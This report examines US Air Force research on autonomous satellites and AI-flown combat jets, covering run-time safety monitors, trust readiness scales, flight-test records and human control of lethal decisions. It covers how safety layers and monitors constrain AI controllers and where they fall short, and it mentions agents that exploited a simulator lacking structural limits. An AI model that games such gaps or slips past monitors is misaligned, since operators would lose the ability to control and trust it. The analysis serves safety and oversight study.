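In orbit, the network kept the sensor away from the Sun throughout. After about 1,250 seconds it stopped meeting the 30-degree requirement, because the Sun had moved towards the target direction and the network turned the sensor away to avoid it. This was right if protecting the sensor mattered more than the observation. No position of the sensor can meet both requirements when the Sun is within 15 degrees of the target direction.

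The team also tested a watchdog, a statistical model that predicts a network's performance from its internal activity. On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the network missed its target. That much warning would be useful to an operator, but one success does not show how often the watchdog would raise false alarms.

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. The satellite's orientation in the tests was usually within 5 degrees of its orientation in flight. However, the team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position, which nobody could have known precisely in advance. Before a flight, the tests can only give a range of expected behaviour.

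The flight is better evidence for the network than for run time assurance, whose performance the team left for a later paper. The network chose only the directions in which the satellite should point. Other software turned those directions into movements of the reaction wheels, which rotate the satellite. When a network gives instructions at that level, engineers cannot use the filter described above. They have to switch to another controller or adjust the network's instructions, and both methods tend to intervene more than necessary. Pointing a satellite is also safer than flying it close to another one, so the hardest part of the STARS mission has not yet been tested in space.

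### Rating trust separately from maturity

NASA's technology readiness levels rate a technology's maturity from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use). In 2019 the Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, set up a group on trusted autonomy in space. Its members, led by Hobbs, thought a single scale was not enough for autonomous systems, because people have to hand over authority to them. Their Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels therefore have two axes, each from 1 to 9.

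The first axis rates the autonomy itself on how well tests have shown that it works, how realistic the test environment was, how finished the software is and how well it fits with its operators. In the group's hypothetical example, a neural network for docking reaches level 7 when a real satellite in orbit practises with a simulated partner, which avoids any risk of collision. At level 8, two real satellites approach each other in stages, and an operator must approve each stage.

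The second axis rates trust by who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable, and in what conditions.

| Trust level | Who has to be satisfied | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The designer | The concept, then the performance of the task |
| 3–4 | A tester | One task, then several conditions, including some that could cause errors |
| 5 | An operator | Simulation |
| 6 | An operator | A relevant environment, such as the flight hardware |
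| 7 | An operator | Real operations |
| 8 | An operator | Several conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators | Several conditions |

High trust with low readiness is a sign of overtrust, so a programme manager can use the two ratings to track roughly how well trust is calibrated. Hobbs and colleagues present the levels as a starting point for discussion. The definitions still need work, because one line about early software prototypes appears word for word at both level 3 and level 7 of the first axis.

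Hobbs and colleagues say that more research is needed before STARS can be placed on the scale. They built a prototype screen on which operators can set limits and see when and why the safety layer intervened, but left studying its effect on operators to future work. The agenda of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *AI for Contested Space Workshop* (2025) lists a talk on an operator study by Kyle Dunlap of AFRL, a co-author of the STARS paper, but gives no findings. These sources therefore provide no evidence that the screen helps operators trust the system the right amount, or that one person can supervise many satellites with it.

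### Is it the likeliest route to certification?

In the tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues call run time assurance a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers. Commercial aviation rules require evidence about any dangerous failure more likely than once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years of flying, so testing a network cannot provide that evidence, and mathematical proof works only for simple cases. A safety layer is easier to verify than the network because it does not have to perform the mission. Engineers can also retrain the network without verifying the layer again.

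Regulators can build on ASTM's standard for run time assurance in uncrewed aircraft. The first version covered switching systems, and the second allowed for filters. Similar protection is already in use on test aircraft such as the X-62A. Run time assurance therefore looks more promising than proving a network safe directly.

Hobbs told Castrejon, in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, that verification methods typically arrive a decade after the technology they are for, and that she hoped run time assurance would be a stopgap. Mark Mote, the tutorial's second author, made a stronger claim in the same article, saying that engineers could wrap any system in something that guarantees safety and "know nothing" about the algorithm inside. According to the tutorial, however, run time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. The networks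 that learned to rely on their safety layer support that view.

The guarantee also depends on a mathematical model of the vehicle and fails if the real vehicle behaves too differently. Engineers can allow for disturbances, but only within a range they have chosen in advance. The layer needs accurate measurements, because a filter given the wrong distance to another satellite will enforce the wrong speed limit. Someone must also verify the layer, which is harder for a filter that solves an optimisation problem several times a second than for a simple switch. The tutorial adds that extra hardware and software can fail, cost money and give attackers more to target. It advises against run time assurance where a simple controller would be enough.

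Most importantly, the layer enforces only the limits that engineers have written down. A satellite could respect all of them while inspecting the wrong object, or stay in a safe orbit and inspect nothing. Certifying the layer would show that the satellite is unlikely to hit anything or blind its sensors, but the operator would still have to decide whether it should approach the object at all.

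## AI agents that fly combat aircraft

Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), an AFRL programme that Terry Wilson of ACT3 has managed, trains AI agents to fly combat aircraft. Many of the agents learn through reinforcement learning, as the networks in STARS did, and a separate safety layer limits what they can do with the aircraft. In combat, an agent must also deal with an opponent who wants it to fail and, eventually, a decision about whether to fire.

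### Two arguments about speed

Wilson argues for speed in combat. In November 2022 he told a summit of AFRL and the Air Force Test Center that training can produce an agent that reacts "with machine precision", as AFRL reported. Brigadier General Scott Cain, AFRL's commander, later spoke of how quickly forces would have to understand a battle and make decisions (AFRL, 2023).

Dogfights support this argument. In tests in 2023, an AI-flown jet and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). If that was their closing speed, two jets on a collision course would have had about 1.1 seconds left. Reflexes probably matter less in AACO's subject, combat beyond visual range, where pilots find each other by radar and fire missiles from a distance. A machine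 may gain more there from tracking many aircraft at once.

Hobbs wants aerospace to develop autonomy faster and catch up with other industries. She warns that without a strategy for autonomy "we risk other countries moving ahead" (quoted in Zacharias, *Agility Matters*, 2024). In 2024 there was little public evidence that a rival was ahead in developing AI agents that fly combat aircraft. AP's *AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride* reported no indication that China had tested such agents outside a simulator, although a secret programme might leave no public evidence.

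The two arguments support different decisions, and neither is evidence that a particular agent is ready. Fast reactions are a reason to give an aircraft more authority in flight, while foreign competition is a reason to move agents from the laboratory to squadrons sooner. An air force could spend ten years testing a machine that reacts in milliseconds, or introduce within a year an agent that only suggests moves to a pilot.

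### What AACO set out to do

Wilson called AACO's product a "tactical autopilot". It was meant to fight beyond visual range, gather intelligence and work with other aircraft in several roles, at least as well as graduates of the Air Force's weapons school, an advanced course for expert instructors. AFRL's releases on the later flights do not report how the agents scored against such graduates.

The team combined agents that follow written rules with agents that learn. The agents trained for millions of hours in AFSIM, a military simulation program. Wilson said one of the main hurdles was building a simulation with enough reliable models of different aircraft and sensors. Dale Parsons, a test engineer at AFRL, said at the same summit that every planned flight needs tens of thousands of simulated ones, and that demand for simulation exceeded supply.

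The next stage was live flight, in which the team could have an agent fly a real aircraft against human pilots in simulators on the ground, without risk of a collision. Wilson wanted the team to show the agents' value in simulation before paying for flights, and expected the gradual build-up to create trust in AI and expertise among future warfighters.

### How a safety monitor speeds up testing

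The live tests used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program the X-62A to handle like other aircraft. A program called the envelope protection monitor checks the agent's commands and hands control to a safety pilot if a command would put the aircraft in an unsafe state. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

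This is run time assurance with the roles of Auto GCAS reversed, since software flies the aircraft and a person is the backup.

Wilson said the arrangement allows a "fly-fix-fly" approach, in which engineers fly an agent, correct it and fly it again. They can do this quickly because they do not have to show that each new version is safe by itself. AFRL said that during tests in December 2022, engineers switched from one programme's agents to another's in minutes, and the AACO team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran a related programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, estimated that the aircraft had saved at least a year.

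The safety measures therefore made the testing faster, which is good evidence that safety and speed don't always conflict. However, the monitor only protects the aircraft, so an agent with bad tactics could lose every fight without triggering it.

The safety record is also short. Hefron said that pilots never had to take control from the AI during 21 flights before the first dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Those flights did not all test the same agent, because the team kept changing the software, by more than 100,000 lines according to Kohler. Even if they had, 21 flights without a takeover would be consistent with a true takeover rate of up to 13 per cent per flight, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

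### What the flights showed

Several organisations shared the work behind the flights, which press coverage often treats as one project. AFRL's AACO team developed agents for combat beyond visual range. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme had companies and a university laboratory develop agents for dogfights. The Test Pilot School supplied the X-62A and helped run the tests, and an AFRL office outside ACT3 paid for much of the aircraft's conversion.

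| Date | Aircraft | Agents | Person aboard | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | X-62A | AACO | Yes | Fight one simulated aircraft beyond visual range |
| December 2022 | X-62A | ACE | Yes | Dogfight simulated aircraft |
| 25 July 2023 | XQ-58A | AACO | No | Solve a "challenge problem" |
| From September 2023 | X-62A | ACE | Yes | Dogfight crewed F-16s |
| 2 May 2024 | X-62A | Probably ACE | Yes | Dogfight a crewed F-16 with the Air Force secretary aboard |
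| June–July 2026 | Modified F-16 | Not stated | Yes | Control the aircraft in flight |

The XQ-58A flight is the most direct evidence of ACT3's own work. AACO's agents flew the small uncrewed jet for three hours over a test range in Florida. They had already flown ten times on the X-62A and passed ground tests with the drone's hardware. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said the flight proved a "multi-layer safety framework" and that the agent solved a tactically relevant problem. AFRL's release describes neither the layers nor the problem. The flight shows that the team could move its agents from a crewed aircraft to an uncrewed one and fly it safely for three hours, but it provides little evidence of how well the agents fight.

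On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat of the X-62A for about an hour. The AI flew at more than 550 miles per hour, pulled turns of 5g and came within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16. Zacharias writes that the jet performed as well as an experienced pilot, and AP says that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. Hefron, however, had declined to give the results of the first dogfights because they were classified. Kendall's flight showed a senior official's confidence in the AI but added little to the data from earlier tests.

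On 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced the newest flights, in which an AI agent controlled an F-16 modified under VENOM, a joint programme with the Air Force. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. Earlier flights used the one-of-a-kind X-62A, but these tests show that engineers can convert a standard fighter in this way. DARPA did not mention a simulated fight in the announcement.

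Wilson is deputy programme manager of both VENOM and Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the DARPA programme that will use the converted jets to develop agents for multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. DARPA calls its partnership with ACT3 "pivotal" to the work. ACT3 therefore helps to run the programme, but DARPA does not say whether the team supplied any of the software for the first flights.

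### Hobbs's "right-size approach"

Seeing the AI-flown F-16 changed Hobbs's view of how to test such systems. She told Zacharias that what she knew about traditional verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need) "wasn't going to help us use this technology fast". She asked what "right-size approach" would be quick and competitive "without compromising safety or mission".

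Hobbs suggests changing the order of work, not testing less. She recommends the software industry's "minimal viable product", an early version that a team builds cheaply and then improves, rather than trying to get every requirement right at the start. This suits a learned controller, because engineers can't fully specify its behaviour in advance. Zacharias also mentions run time assurance as a way to keep an autonomous system within its authority. He is a sympathetic source, since he co-wrote *Autonomous Horizons II* and was promoting an industry task force on autonomy.

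Hobbs leaves open how to "right-size" testing. One reasonable answer is to match the testing to the harm a failure could do with the protections in place. By that standard, a crude agent may fly on the X-62A, which has a monitor, a safety pilot and simulated weapons, while an uncrewed jet with real missiles needs far more evidence. Software companies can release unfinished products because they can usually repair the damage, which isn't possible after a missile hits the wrong aircraft.

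Repeated flight testing is also harder in Hobbs's other field, space. She said that chances to test there are "few and far between", and that a small drone or even an F-16 costs much less to use than a spacecraft.

At the 2022 summit, Ken Blackburn of AFRL, who is not described as a member of ACT3, gave another reason for early testing. He said counting delay as a major risk changes how a team tests. Delay can leave crews flying dangerous missions that a machine could take over. But a programme manager can measure a missed deadline far more easily than a rare failure, so the deadline may get too much weight.

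### Systems that keep learning

Rogers wants autonomous systems to learn from experience and pass the knowledge on to others. "That's culture," he told Defense Daily, adding that he "absolutely" had to have it. This ability would be useful in combat because a drone that discovered how an enemy jams its radar could share that knowledge with the others before they met the same jammer. The article is undated, but it appeared after 8 November 2023, the date of an event shown in one of its photographs.

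A system that keeps learning may no longer be the one that engineers tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent completes 300 simulated missions without attacking a forbidden target. The team could then claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent would attack one in fewer than 1 per cent of similar missions. That claim applies only to the version tested, so after an update the team has to repeat the tests or show that the change could not affect the result. Sharing lessons across a fleet also spreads mistakes. A wrong lesson from one fight could cause the same error in every aircraft, rather than in a single pilot, and an enemy might try to teach the fleet such a lesson.

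AACO's engineers updated their agents between flights, so they could check each new version before it flew, and the monitor protected the aircraft if they missed something. If a drone changed its own behaviour during a mission, engineers could not check the change before it took effect.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who buys fighters and advanced aircraft for the Air Force, described a partial solution in the AFA panel discussion *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026). The Air Force separates flight autonomy, which keeps an aircraft from crashing and follows a route, from mission autonomy, which chooses tactics. Flight autonomy is part of the aircraft's safety certification and rarely changes. Mission autonomy works within flight autonomy's limits, so engineers can update it often. Helfrich wants these updates to happen overnight or between flights.

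This division preserves the evidence that the aircraft is safe to fly, but engineers would have to renew the evidence about its tactics, and about which targets it will propose to attack, after every relevant update. Helfrich acknowledged part of the problem when another panellist suggested that AI agents could write the updates. He said the Air Force had to make sure that such updates didn't take people out of decisions to use lethal force.

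### When there is no safety pilot

The X-62A's good record depends partly on a human backup in the cockpit. But the Air Force plans a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed jets, many of them Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2023, Hamilton's answer to the lack of a pilot was the layered safety framework on the XQ-58A. Helfrich's is flight autonomy that limits the rest of the software. Both are sensible, but each needs its own evidence, because the X-62A's record does not show how well an automatic backup works.

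Another weakness is that simulations can differ from real flight. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told AP that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, DARPA's agents consistently beat people in early simulations that had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Some of their winning moves might have broken a real jet. The team added structural limits before the live dogfights. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports differences between the first flights and the simulations, but no major problems.

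Flight data can correct a simulator's model of the aircraft, but the model of the enemy is much harder to correct because the enemy may have unknown weapons and will look for tactics that confuse the agent. In the VENOM announcement, Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed AIR at DARPA until July 2026, said that hard questions remained about how well AI would fight, and how far people could trust it, amid the "extreme fog and friction" of a real war. His assessment was more cautious than the publicity around the flights.

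### Airmen's trust in 2026

Whether airmen trust AI became a prominent question in 2026, but most people who discussed it publicly were not part of ACT3. The "expert" in the headline of Barrett (2026), *‘It’s not science fiction’*, is Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons. Hiatt expects people to start in the control loop and eventually leave it. He has a commercial interest in that outcome, and drone defense is a special case because a defender may have only seconds to stop a mass of drones.

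In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. Kendall, who had left office by then, put more weight on practice. He said people have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time" through simulations and exercises, according to Stassis (2026) in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*.

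Helfrich describes pilots who tried out control screens for uncrewed aircraft. At first they wanted to see everything, as if they were flying the drone themselves. With practice they asked for less, and flights from an F-22 then matched what they had seen in simulation. Helfrich takes this as growing trust, but it could equally be the start of overtrust, because a pilot who sees less has fewer chances to notice a mistake. To find out, researchers would have to give pilots both faulty and good drones and see whether the pilots noticed the difference.

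DARPA's ACE programme had tried to measure trust more directly. Pilots flew small training jets with sensors that recorded their physical responses while they managed a wider battle and an agent handled the dogfight. These responses are only clues, because a calm pilot may trust the agent the right amount or too much.

People can also have good reasons to lose trust in automation. Shannon Pallone of the Space Force, who was on the same panel as Helfrich, said her team had to remove the automation from one system because battle managers could not understand its answers or justify them to their superiors. She said automation could return once they understood how it reached its decisions. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey warned that if systems become too complex too fast, people lose the intuition they need to judge whether an output makes sense. He recommended starting with narrow decisions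 that people can check.

In May 2026 Vice President JD Vance told graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, however, calls for an "AI-first force" and a move from deliberate experimentation to use across the whole organisation.

### Who decides to fire

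After his flight in 2024, Kendall told AP that he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons. An hour of dogfighting cannot justify that trust, because it tested only how the agent manoeuvres against a known opponent. A decision to fire also depends on identifying the target, the risk to other people and the rules for using force.

Arms control experts and humanitarian groups object to machines that might kill without further human approval. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned against "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software" and called for an urgent international response. Better performance would not satisfy those who think a person should always make such decisions. Kendall told AP that it is "a security risk not to have it". This is a serious argument for AI-flown aircraft, but it does not show that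 the AI must decide when to kill.

Strauss (2024) reports in *Up to Speed* that other officials promise there will always be human oversight when weapons are involved. In 2026, Helfrich said that having a human make the decision to use lethal force is a "red line" for the Air Force.

How much the promise means depends on when the person decides and what they know. Helfrich compares the pilot to a coach who calls plays for four uncrewed aircraft. A pilot who examines a target and approves one shot has fully made the decision, but one who approves an attack on a whole group from a simplified screen, with only seconds to decide, may only be confirming what the software has chosen. Helfrich's team uses a simulator that records the software's commands and the inputs behind them. Pilots can study its choices afterwards, which should improve later decisions but cannot stop a shot that has already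 been fired.

Wilson's argument for machine reactions is therefore hard to reconcile with the red line in a dogfight, where waiting for approval could lose the advantage. They are easier to reconcile beyond visual range, if the pilot has time to judge the target while the machine handles the flying. The red line is Helfrich's statement of Air Force policy. It cannot be counted as ACT3's position, because Wilson's reported remarks on AACO concern performance and flight safety.
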